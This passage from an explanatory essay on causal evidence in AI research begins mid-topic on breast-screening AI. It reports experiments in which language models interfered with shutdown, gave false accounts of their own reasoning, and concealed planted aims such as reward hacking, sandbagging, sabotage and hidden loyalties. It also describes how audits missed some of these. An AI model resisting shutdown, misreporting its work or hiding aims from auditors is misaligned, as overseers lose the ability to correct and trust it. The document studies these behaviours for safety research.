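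Hospitals can also deal with this problem by testing the system again. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 when Denmark's programme introduced AI. It also reports a German study of 463,094 women in which detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither comparison was randomised, but they make it less likely that the benefit depends on something peculiar to southern Sweden. Averaging such studies is less informative. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* calculates a detection ratio of 1.13 from MASAI and two other studies but advises against using it, because the studies addressed different questions. In one, AI replaced a radiologist, and in another it assisted a radiologist who would otherwise have read alone.

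### Why some models resisted shutdown

In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave language models a series of arithmetic problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. Some models interfered with the shutdown so that they could continue, in some cases despite instructions to allow it. One explanation is that these models have a drive to survive. Another is that their instructions to finish the problems conflicted with their instructions to allow a shutdown, and they had no clear guidance about which came first.

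Researchers at Google DeepMind tested these explanations by changing the instructions. They ran the company's Gemini 2.5 Pro model 1,000 times under each of the following conditions.

| Condition | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing a shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and told that the model would be erased and replaced | 100% |
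| Without the clarified instructions, but asked to shut down only after finishing the problems | 100% |

The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts to hand in the answers early, so the figure of 7 per cent doesn't mean that the model fought the shutdown in the other 93 per cent of runs. They also gave the clarified instructions to OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and saw no resistance in 500 runs of each version.

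When Palisade tried clearer instructions, resistance fell but did not disappear. The DeepMind researchers tested Palisade's wording and found it less effective than their own. In a later one-week project published by BlueDot, which runs training in AI safety, a participant repeated Palisade's experiment with o4-mini. The model resisted in about 15 of 100 runs with Palisade's wording and in none of 100 with DeepMind's. Palisade had found resistance in 23.4 per cent of runs with the same model. The difference between the two results for Palisade's wording could be chance, since 100 runs give only a rough estimate, but the drop from 15 to none almost certainly isn't. If the true rate had stayed at 15 per cent, the probability of 100 runs without resistance would be 0.85¹⁰⁰, or about one in 11 million.

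### A changed prompt as an intervention

The text given to a model is called its prompt. Suppose we collected records from companies that use language models and found less resistance where the prompts were clearer. This would only be a correlation. Careful staff might write clearer prompts and also set tasks that a shutdown hardly disrupts. But in the DeepMind experiment, the researchers chose the wording, and each run began with the same model and the same problems. Nothing about the model or its task could influence which prompt it received. In a causal graph, no arrow would run into the wording, so the difference in compliance is the wording's effect:

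P(complies | do(clarified prompt)) − P(complies | do(earlier prompt)) = 1.00 − 0.84 = 0.16

The researchers therefore know that changing the wording raised compliance by about 16 percentage points, even though they know nothing about the computations inside the model. They are less sure which part of the change mattered. The clarified prompt stated the order of priority, but it also told the model to keep requesting problems, because some earlier runs had failed only when the model stopped without requesting more. This second instruction may have caused part of the increase. The last row of the table is better evidence that conflict between instructions caused the resistance, because the researchers removed the conflict in that test by changing when the shutdown came.

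The experiment also counts heavily against a strong drive to survive. Such a drive should make the model resist shutdown after it finishes the problems, and resist more when it is told it will be erased, but neither happened. The model's written reasoning fits the other explanation. When the model failed to comply, its reasoning often included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. This would be weak evidence alone, because written reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's answer, but it suggested a cause that the researchers could then test by changing the prompt.

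The results are less informative about a weak drive. The researchers added the threat of erasure only to the clarified prompt, with which the model always complied. That instruction was so clear that a slight preference for survival might have had no effect. Such a preference would have been easier to detect with the earlier prompt, where compliance was 84 per cent. With 1,000 runs of each version, a fall of five points would have been clearly distinguishable from chance. The DeepMind researchers accept that a mild preference is possible, and say only that this experiment provides little evidence for one.

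Some people who worry about AI risk object that a drive to survive was never the main concern. A model trying to finish almost any task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't finish the task afterwards. On this view, the experiments show the same reasoning that could become dangerous in more capable systems, and a clear instruction outweighs that reasoning without removing it. Others reply that a goal that comes from the prompt is much easier to control than one the model carries from task to task. Both sides can accept the experimental results, which support the claim, worrying in itself, that models may resist shutdown to finish an assigned task, but not the claim that they value survival for its own sake.

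Other experiments have varied the prompt less carefully. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed models in a simulation where they needed energy to survive. GPT-4o attacked another agent in 83.3 per cent of runs, but in only 16.7 per cent when the prompt called the simulation a game. The four other models tested under the same conditions never attacked. Judging by the percentages, each condition probably had only six runs. If so, a difference this large would arise about 8 per cent of the time even if the prompt had no effect.

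### How much clean trials can prove

A thousand runs without resistance do not show that resistance never happens. If each run independently has probability p of resistance, the probability of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p we can't exclude with 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this probability 0.05. When p is small, it is very close to 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three.

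| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

DeepMind's 1,000 clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent. If companies sent the model a million shutdown requests, it could fail 3,000 times. That rate matters little if a failure only spoils an arithmetic exercise, but it matters a great deal if one failure could cause a disaster. Testers would need millions of clean runs to rule out a one-in-a-million risk, and a single failure among them would raise the upper limit on the estimated failure rate.

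Even these limits apply only to the conditions tested. A thousand runs with one prompt give a large sample of what the model does with that prompt, but they cover only one of the prompts people might write. More runs of the same test would not show what the model does when the shutdown looks like a technical fault, or when a user urges it to save its work first, both of which BlueDot's participant suggests as further tests. Testers also can't assume that a model acts the same way when it has no sign of being tested.

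The model may change too. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, point out that companies update models whose internals they keep secret, and sometimes withdraw old versions. They cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which scores differed by up to 60 per cent between versions of the same models three months apart. A commercial product may also contain hidden instructions and filters, so its behaviour may not be due to the language model alone. One example from such a product can still show that something is possible, but researchers can't assume that a failure rate measured on one version applies to the next.

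### Anecdotes, motives and imitation

Much of the evidence about models' motives is weaker than the shutdown experiments. In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, criticise research on "scheming". An AI system schemes when it secretly pursues aims its developers did not intend. They compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers were thrilled when the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" on seeing a swan, but they did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance. When Herbert Terrace recorded everything his own chimpanzee signed, he found that the trainers had been prompting the animal without realising it.

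Summerfield and colleagues see similar mistakes in work on AI. In one famous example, GPT-4 supposedly tried to hire a worker online and deceived him into solving a test meant to keep computers out. People who repeat the story often omit that a researcher suggested the website and did the browsing. Other studies report how often a model misbehaves but have no control condition. Summerfield and colleagues also argue that results like those of the shutdown tests often sound alarming mainly because of the cover story. A model told both to finish its task and to shut down may waver, and researchers then report that it tried to avoid shutdown. They suggest testing whether a model also wavers in a harmless version, in which it must recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If it wavered just as often, the shutdown result would look much less like a wish to survive.

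These criticisms are fair, and DeepMind's experiment addresses several of them by comparing conditions and reporting how often each outcome occurred. But an anecdote whose circumstances are reported accurately can still show that a model is capable of something, which is often reason enough to investigate.

The broader evidence was still weak a year later. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025 and rated the evidence for self-preservation only "weakly plausible". This rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability that models have such a tendency. None of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in real use.

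Better experiments may still leave the question of motive open, because language models learn from human writing. People often write about wanting to live, and they plead, bargain and make excuses when threatened. A model trained on this text may produce the same words whether or not it has anything like a wish to survive. Suppose a model with such a wish would plead in 60 per cent of runs, and a model that only imitates people would plead in 50 per cent. One plea would then multiply the odds of a real wish by only 1.2. More runs would measure the rate of pleading precisely, but we couldn't tell which explanation that rate supports without knowing what rate each one predicts, which we currently don't.

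*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) takes a firmer view. It found that longer prompts increased talk of self-preservation in 10 of 12 models, while restrictive prompts reduced it in most. It concludes that such talk reflects human writing about survival, not an emerging self. That may well be true, but the experiment shows only that prompts affect what models say about survival. We would expect that under either explanation, since a being with a real wish to live might also say more about it when a question invites it to.

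Summerfield and colleagues extend the point from words to actions. An actor can play a gangster without being inclined to crime, and the character's behaviour on stage doesn't predict the actor's behaviour at home. Similarly, a model that blackmails someone in an invented story may only be continuing the story. This is a good reason not to infer a lasting motive from one scenario, but it is less reassuring about safety. A model in real use may act the same part if it meets a situation that resembles the story. It could then block a real shutdown by imitating a frightened character, even if it has no lasting motive to avoid being shut down.

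The imitation objection also applies to reassuring behaviour. Human writing contains plenty of calm acceptance, and companies train their models to be cooperative. A model's statement that it doesn't mind being switched off may reproduce what it learned, just as a plea to stay on may. The statement is therefore poor evidence that the model has no wish to survive.

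## How a language model adds two numbers, a claim that needs evidence from inside

A model's account of how it works can be as unreliable as its statements about survival. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic report asking the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model to add 36 and 59. It answered 95 and, when asked how it got this, described the method taught in school: add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The researchers traced the model's internal activity and found that it had used a different method.

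### Why correct answers cannot reveal the method

A system could add two-digit numbers in several ways. It could carry digits, as taught at school. It could have memorised all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Or it could estimate the total, work out the last digit separately, and combine the two. If all three methods always work, each gives a correct answer with probability 1, so correct answers don't change the odds between the methods, however many we collect.

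Networks can add in quite different ways. In *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a small network only to add, then examined it. The network processed the digit positions in separate, parallel streams and used different algorithms for different positions.

We can learn more about how a system adds from its mistakes than from its correct answers. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that behavioural tests can help identify a mechanism if researchers look for the errors a particular algorithm would produce. Someone who forgets to carry gets 85 for 36 + 59, which is 10 too low. Someone who combines the correct last digit with a poor estimate might get 85 or 105. A system that had only memorised sums would fail on any it had never seen. However, most language models add small numbers well, so they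 make few mistakes to learn from.

The method matters because it affects how the model performs on new problems. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that two models may behave identically on a test even though one uses a sound method and the other uses a shortcut that fails elsewhere.

This need for internal evidence doesn't support the Russo–Williamson thesis. One can show that changing 59 to 58 in the prompt changes the answer to 94 just by changing the prompt. But the claim that the model adds without carrying needs evidence about the mechanism because it is itself a claim about a mechanism. Someone who thinks statistics are enough to establish causes could readily accept that.

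### What the researchers found inside

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It splits text into short pieces called tokens and represents each token by a long list of numbers, called its activations. Each layer in turn updates these numbers. In each layer, attention heads move information between tokens, and then artificial neurons process each token separately.

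A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a substitute for the neurons, made of as many as 30 million "features". Only a few hundred are active on a typical token, and many respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. For a given prompt, they could then draw a graph of the active features, with arrows showing how much each contributed to later ones. To find out what the addition features respond to, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 through the model.

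The graph for 36 + 59 has two main routes. On one, a feature for final digits 6 and 9 activates a feature for totals ending in 5. On the other, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for totals near 92. The only number between 88 and 96 that ends in 5 is 95, so the two routes together give the answer without a separate step for carrying. Ameisen and colleagues divide the second route into two, one more precise than the other.

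The graph describes the substitute, which may not work the same way as the original model, so the researchers intervened on the original. They usually suppressed a group of features by reversing the sign of their activity, then let the model finish its calculation.

| Change inside the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Suppress "ends in 6" | The answer is 98 |
| Suppress "ends in 9" | The answer is 91 |
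| Suppress "6 and 9 as final digits" | The answers spread over a range of about 5 |
| Suppress the rough size of either number | The rough total weakens, but the last-digit route is unaffected |
| In a citation, replace "6 and 9" with "9 and 9" | The predicted year changes from 1995 to 1998 |

In the first two results, the last digit changes while the tens digit stays the same, as we would expect if the model works them out separately. The exact digits are less informative. An answer of 98 might suggest that the model added 9 to itself when the 6 was missing, but by the same reasoning the second answer should have been 92. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. If the wrong digit were random, at least one of the two answers would fit this idea by chance 21 per cent of the time.

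The citation is a better test. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, although the text contained no addition problem. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model gave a year ending in 8, as expected from the new feature's label.

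These experiments are good evidence that the two routes exist, but the method is incomplete. In a smaller model, the best substitute predicted the same next token as the original on only half of a set of test prompts. For each graph, the researchers add corrections that make the outputs match, but the two may still reach the output in different ways. The graphs also take the behaviour of the attention heads as given, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why it moved. Lindsey and colleagues say that they get satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. They add that their way of intervening guarantees some of the agreement between a graph and the model's internal activity, so they give most weight to changes in the model's answers.

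### The model's account of its own method

The model's description of its method was partly right, since it did combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit. But when the researchers traced the answer in the longer conversation, they found the same features active, and the tens digit came from the rough estimate, not from a carried 1. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add as training adjusted its internal connections until its sums came out right, but learned to explain addition by imitating explanations that people write.

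A model that writes out its reasoning before it answers might be more reliable, because the answer can then depend on what it has written. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples. In the first, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it really did work from the square root of 64. The other two required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly. In the second example, it claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation. In the third, it had to multiply the cosine by 5, and the user mentioned having got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed that it had worked backwards from the user's answer, dividing 4 by 5.

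Behavioural evidence could have exposed this last example too. When the researchers changed the user's suggested answer, the model's reasoning consistently arrived at the new one, whereas in the square-root problem it always ended with the correct answer. This intervention on the prompt shows that the suggestion determined the conclusion. The internal evidence showed how it did so, and suppressing the features for the backward step moved the model's response away from 0.8.

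Three chosen examples show that written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its answer, but not how often it does. Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Haiku in October 2024, and later models may differ. Written reasoning can still suggest explanations to test, as it did in the shutdown experiments, but researchers shouldn't use it to decide which explanation is right.

### Reading, removing and replacing an internal value

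Different methods for connecting a model's internal values with its behaviour support different conclusions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort these conclusions by Pearl's "ladder" of causal questions. The first rung is association, or what goes together with what. The second is intervention, or what changes when we change something. The third is counterfactuals, or what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not by itself justify a claim on a higher one.

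Probing belongs on the first rung. A researcher records a model's activations on many prompts and trains a simple program to predict something from them, such as whether the model will refuse a request. If the program succeeds, the activations carry information about refusal, but the model may not use that information. For example, one part of the model might detect the word "bomb" in the prompt, while a different part makes the model refuse. The word would then be a confounder, so the first part's activity would predict refusals well, but changing that activity would not affect them.

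Ablation belongs on the second rung. The researcher removes an internal value, often by setting it to zero, and sees what happens to the output. In activation patching, the researcher replaces the value with one recorded on another prompt. Both methods measure quantities of the form P(refuses | do(h = h′)), where h is the internal value and h′ is its replacement.

Lindsey and colleagues used a similar replacement to test a mediator. Given a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered "Austin". The graph suggested that the model first identified the state as Texas. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the intermediate step affects the answer, but the graph also had a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so Texas was not a complete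 mediator.

Joshi and colleagues use refusals to show what each kind of evidence supports.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal | Information about refusal is present | Whether the model uses it |
| Changing the activations changes the refusal rate | These activations affect refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new prompts |
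| A known change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt | That change would have worked in that case | Whether it would work in other cases |

Counterfactual questions are easier to answer about a network than about a patient in one respect, because researchers can rerun the network on the same prompt with one internal value changed and compare the results. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that such experiments are perfectly reproducible and that researchers can intervene at any point in the network.

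Many different changes to a model's activations might count as recognising that a request is harmful, and whether the model would then have refused may depend on which change we choose. Joshi and colleagues complain that researchers often treat results from the first two rungs as evidence for counterfactual claims of this kind. For example, someone may find that removing a group of components changes a behaviour and conclude that the group is the key mechanism. The experiment shows only that removing the group in that way had an effect on those prompts.

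### Relating an algorithm to the network that runs it

In the model, the algorithm's step "the total ends in 5" is a pattern across many neurons. Nobody can change the pattern without changing at least one neuron, so the neurons are a vertical mechanism in Kincaid's sense and can't go into the same causal graph as the pattern.

Causal abstraction avoids the problem by using two graphs. One describes the network and the other describes a simpler algorithm. A map between them specifies which patterns in the network correspond to which values in the algorithm. The algorithm is a good summary if it makes no difference whether we intervene before or after translating:

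translate(network after a change) = algorithm after the corresponding change

Replacing a value inside the model can distinguish algorithms that give the same answer to every sum. Suppose we run the model on 36 + 59 but replace its internal value for the final digits 6 and 9 with its value for 1 and 2. If the model adds by carrying, it now has nothing to carry, because 1 + 2 is only 3, so it should answer 83. If it combines a last digit with a separate rough total, the rough total is still in the nineties, so it should answer 93. Researchers can make many such replacements and count how often the model's answer matches each algorithm's.

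The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku show why an algorithm that gets every sum right may still be only an approximate summary of how the model adds. When the researchers suppressed "ends in 6", the model answered 98. A rule that picks the number nearest to 92 with the right last digit gives 95 for the original problem, but it would give 88 if the last digit became 8. The more precise of the two routes for size may explain the difference. This isn't a clean test of the rule, though, because reversing a feature's activity is a cruder change than replacing one digit with another.

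Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which means matching a network's answers, from explanatory faithfulness, which means matching its steps. They point out that we already know every number in a network and can calculate its output exactly, yet still don't understand how it solves problems. A complete list of the parts therefore explains very little, and the difficult task is to find a simpler description that still predicts the effects of interventions.

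### Tests that several explanations pass

The map between network and algorithm can itself perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. For example, a very simple network might add a and b using a middle layer that only copies the two numbers and a last layer that adds them. To test the false claim that the middle layer has already calculated the total, we describe that layer by two quantities, the total s = a + b and the number b.

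Suppose we run the network on 3 + 4 and replace s with the total from 5 + 1, so that s = 6 and b = 4. In the network's own values, this is a = 2 and b = 4, so the last layer gives 6. The false claim also predicts 6, and it will pass every other test of this kind.

We could just as easily "show" that the middle layer calculates the difference d = a − b and that the last layer calculates d + 2b. In the same two runs, d changes from −1 to 4 while b remains 4. These values translate back to a = 8 and b = 4, for which the network answers 12, and the formula gives the same result, 4 + 2 × 4 = 12. We calculated both the total and the difference ourselves when we chose the map, and the network's middle layer calculated neither.

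These maps use only addition and subtraction. A more flexible map could do much harder calculations itself, so many more algorithms could be fitted to the same network. Researchers can guard against this by repeating the test on a network with random connections. If the algorithm fits that network equally well, the fit comes from the map rather than from anything the original network learned. Joshi and colleagues report a similar problem with automatic descriptions of features, which can score well even on random structure.

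Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true division into parts. They would judge a description by how well it helps people understand, predict and control the network, much as biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that each network has a unique underlying explanation that researchers should try to match. The first view is reasonable when two descriptions are compatible, as descriptions of cells and molecules are. It doesn't help with the claims that the model carries and that it estimates, because they predict different answers when someone replaces the final digits.

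Redundancy can also produce competing explanations. Suppose two groups of neurons each supply the last digit of a total, and either is enough. Removing (or "ablating") either group alone has no effect, which would suggest that neither matters. If researchers instead look for the smallest set of components, or "circuit", that still gives correct answers, they may find one that includes the first group or one that includes the second. Each circuit reproduces the behaviour perfectly but leaves out part of the mechanism.

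The choice of prompts can also make it impossible to distinguish between two explanations. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model whose training text mentions only male doctors and no other men. A neuron that makes the model choose masculine words might respond to doctors or to men. Only the first would suggest a biased model, but prompts like the training text could not show which is correct. Researchers would have to test prompts about a female doctor or a man with another job.

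Even a successful intervention can mislead researchers about how a network works. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, cites work by Makelov and colleagues showing that a change to a network's activations can alter its answer through a dormant route that normally plays no part in the behaviour. Quirke also cites Méloux and colleagues, who found that the scores used to identify circuits vary a lot between inputs, so the circuit researchers find may depend on small changes in the inputs or settings.

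### A stress test of attention heads

Quirke's own experiments show that a claim can pass three reasonable tests and fail a fourth. Researchers often say that an attention head has a particular job, such as selecting addition, after finding that removing the head damages the behaviour, that a probe can read the task from its activations, and that restoring the activations repairs the damage. Quirke's fourth test was whether the activations could also transfer the task to another prompt. If a head selects addition, moving its activations from an addition problem into a subtraction problem should make the model add.

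In one experiment, Quirke removed five selected attention heads from Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small language model, and tested it on adding and subtracting clock times. The logarithm of the correct answer's probability fell by 1.875, equivalent to dividing the probability by about 6.5. For every other kind of problem, the equivalent factor was at most 1.6. Restoring the leading head's normal activations while the model read the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage. A probe of the selected heads identified the kind of problem with 77 to 91 per cent accuracy, depending on the kind.

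Quirke then copied the leading head's activations from an addition problem into a subtraction problem. This raised the log probability of the addition answer by 1.209, which multiplies the probability by about 3.4. As a control, Quirke used activations from another subtraction problem, which should not make the model add. These raised the log probability slightly more, by 1.338, or a factor of 3.8. Quirke concludes that the head carried general information about the prompt, not an instruction to add.

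None of the heads that Quirke tested passed all four tests. The full transfer test covered about 8 of the 15 combinations of three models and five kinds of problem, and many of its results lack confidence intervals. Quirke also tried the method on cases where a transferable instruction was known to exist. It detected the instruction when the receiving prompt left the task open. When the instruction had to override another, it succeeded in only one of three small networks trained for the purpose. The test may therefore have missed such instructions in the heads Quirke studied, or other components may carry them. But the experiment shows that the first three tests aren't enough to establish what a head does.

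The addition feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku has some evidence of the kind that these heads lacked. In the *Polymer* citation, which contains no explicit sum, the researchers replaced the feature for one pair of final digits with the feature for another, and the year changed to the one they expected. A general disturbance would be unlikely to produce that particular year. This is only one example, and Quirke's results suggest adding a control when repeating it, by inserting a feature for a different pair of digits whose sum also ends in 5, such as 7 and 8, and checking that the year remains 1995.

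## A model with a planted aim, and what access to its internals added

When researchers traced how a model adds numbers, they already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain, but someone auditing a model for a hidden aim doesn't know what the aim is, or whether there is one. To test how well audits work, researchers train a model to have a particular aim, then ask people who don't know the aim to find it. They can also measure what access to the model's internals adds by having auditors attempt the task with and without it.

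### The blind audit of 2025

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted an aim in a language model and challenged four teams to find it. The aim was a form of reward hacking, which means getting high scores in training in ways the developers did not intend. The researchers trained the model on documents that described the behaviour and trained it to conceal its aim. Three teams found the aim, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues recount in *AuditBench* (2026).

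Four teams are too few to show what kind of access made the difference. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) notes that human auditors vary in skill and cannot repeat the game once they know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave the challenge to an AI agent, which can start afresh any number of times. The agent could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the aim in 13 per cent of runs, and often failed because it settled on a wrong idea early. Combining the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42 per cent. The gain is modest, since just four independent runs would include at least one success 43 per cent of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Anthropic had also used this game to develop the agent, so the figures may not be typical.

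Anthropic reports that the interpretability tools and searching the training data were both "key" to winning, but not how much each contributed. Suppose agents succeed 5 per cent of the time with neither and 40 per cent of the time with both. If they succeed 35 per cent of the time with the training data alone, adding access to internals gains only 5 points. If they succeed only 5 per cent of the time with either one alone, the two help only in combination. To know which is true, researchers have to test agents with neither, with each alone, and with both.

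The difference matters because training data are a separate kind of evidence from both behavioural and interpretability evidence. They can show how a model came to have an aim, so they are mechanistic evidence in Illari's sense, but reading them does not require looking inside the network. They were unusually revealing in this case because the researchers had written documents describing the behaviour, which would not exist for an aim that arose by accident.

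In one of Anthropic's example runs, internal evidence from an interpretability tool led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent then confirmed this with behavioural evidence, by talking to the model.

### Getting models to reveal a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) more directly compared methods that use a model's internals with methods that don't. They trained models to use a secret while denying that they knew it. One kind gave hints about a secret word, another followed a coded instruction, and a third answered questions as if it knew the user's gender. A smaller model then had to guess the secret.

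When the auditor asked about the secret directly, the best methods needed no access to the model's internals. In one, the auditor writes the opening words of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. In another, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own. These methods succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time for the coded instruction and the user's gender. Reading the model's activations also helped in these two cases, but not as much. No method worked well for the secret word.

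Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without using its secret, so its activations may contain no trace of the secret. Internal methods therefore share a weakness with behavioural tests, because both need a prompt that makes the model use what it is hiding. Internal evidence improved the guesses in most cases when the model had to use its secret to answer ordinary questions. The same readings from the original model, before it learned the secret, generally did not improve them.

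In an earlier draft, internal methods looked unrealistically good at finding the secret word because the researchers had trained the models on little except the secret, which left an exaggerated trace in their activations. The researchers corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training data.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench tests auditing tools on a much larger set of models. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions of the model for each behaviour, using either documents or example conversations to plant it and either weaker or stronger training against confessing it. An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each run with ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess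 was right.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Outside: the model continues plain text, with a helper model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Outside: the model writes the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Outside: the auditor starts the model's replies, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Outside: these three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Outside: results of a separate automated audit | 30.9% |
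| Inside: changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The other internal tools did better than the one in the last row, but their effect depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Among models with weaker concealment, adding an internal tool raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average for those trained on documents, and made almost no difference for those trained on example conversations. Among models with stronger concealment, it lowered the rate by 3 to 4 points for both kinds of training. The four groups are the same size, so the gains and losses nearly cancel.

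A tool can make an audit worse by giving the agent false leads. For example, models whose activations had been shifted towards honesty often confessed to faults they did not have. Agents also failed to use good evidence. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. An internal tool correctly pointed to programming problems and their input and output formats, but the agents kept asking general questions about coding.

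Internal tools did help in some cases. The agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, in 8 with a tool that lists active features, and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. Two of the outside methods each led it to the bias in 15 runs. Another model gave only positive feedback to people from Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped the agent find that behaviour, but having the model write the user's messages did, because the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

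These results don't show that outside evidence is inherently better. The three best methods all had a helper model that generated many varied prompts, and without it they were no better than conversation. The tools that read activations used only 50 general-purpose prompts, and a behaviour that appears only with certain users may not show up in the activations from such prompts. For a fair comparison, researchers would also have to let the helper choose prompts for the internal tools.

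Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the success rates also don't measure how often an auditor would accuse a harmless model.

### Audits that included harmless models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and their collaborators. One team trained five models, of which three were harmless and two sandbagged, meaning that they concealed what they could do by performing badly on tests. Another team tried to identify the sandbaggers using conversation, transcripts and probes of the models' activations. These auditors classified only one model correctly, because they accused all three harmless models and missed one of the sandbaggers.

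The probes detected deception in one sandbagging model across many tests, and Taylor and colleagues judge them much more effective than the outside methods. But they raised false alarms about harmless models that behaved oddly, so the auditors found it hard to know when to trust them.

In a second round, the auditors were allowed to train the models, so they trained each one on a single correct answer from a test and checked whether its score rose sharply. This restored the full performance of every sandbagging model, but it sometimes improved harmless ones too, and the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. They needed access to the weights to train the models, but they measured only behaviour, so access to a model's internals can be valuable even if no one can interpret them.

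Behavioural evidence did much better in a test at Anthropic. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work and added two harmless versions. Using Anthropic's usual audit settings, an automated system produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions, and a human auditor had two hours to review the results. He classified all five models correctly. The system's summaries and scores revealed only one saboteur, because clear examples of sabotage by the other two went unnoticed among thousands of conversations.

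However, the saboteurs had not learned to hide what they were doing, and some stated their intentions in their written reasoning. The result supports relying on behaviour when a model acts on its aim openly in tests, but it provides little evidence about a model that conceals its aim.

### What a clean audit can rule out

People who favour looking inside models argue that a deceptive AI could say whatever its testers wanted to hear, but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that standard behavioural safety measures are not robust against sophisticated deception. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly argues that testers can discover jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) only by trying them, whereas looking inside the model might let developers block them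 systematically.

Behavioural testing can miss a hidden aim. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), none of five black-box techniques detected a planted loyalty unless the auditors already knew whom the model served.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, accepts that behavioural tests have deep flaws but denies that interpretability avoids them. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he writes that he once thought interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but now thinks neither approach can provide them for an AI far more intelligent than people. Current tools describe a network's activity with substantial errors, and an auditor who finds no sign of deception can't easily rule out having missed it. Nanda recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of defence, alongside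 methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning.

We can calculate how much a clean audit should reassure us. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden aim, and that an audit finds 58 per cent of such aims, like the best method in AuditBench, and never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the probability of a hidden aim is:

(0.10 × 0.42) / (0.10 × 0.42 + 0.90) = 0.045

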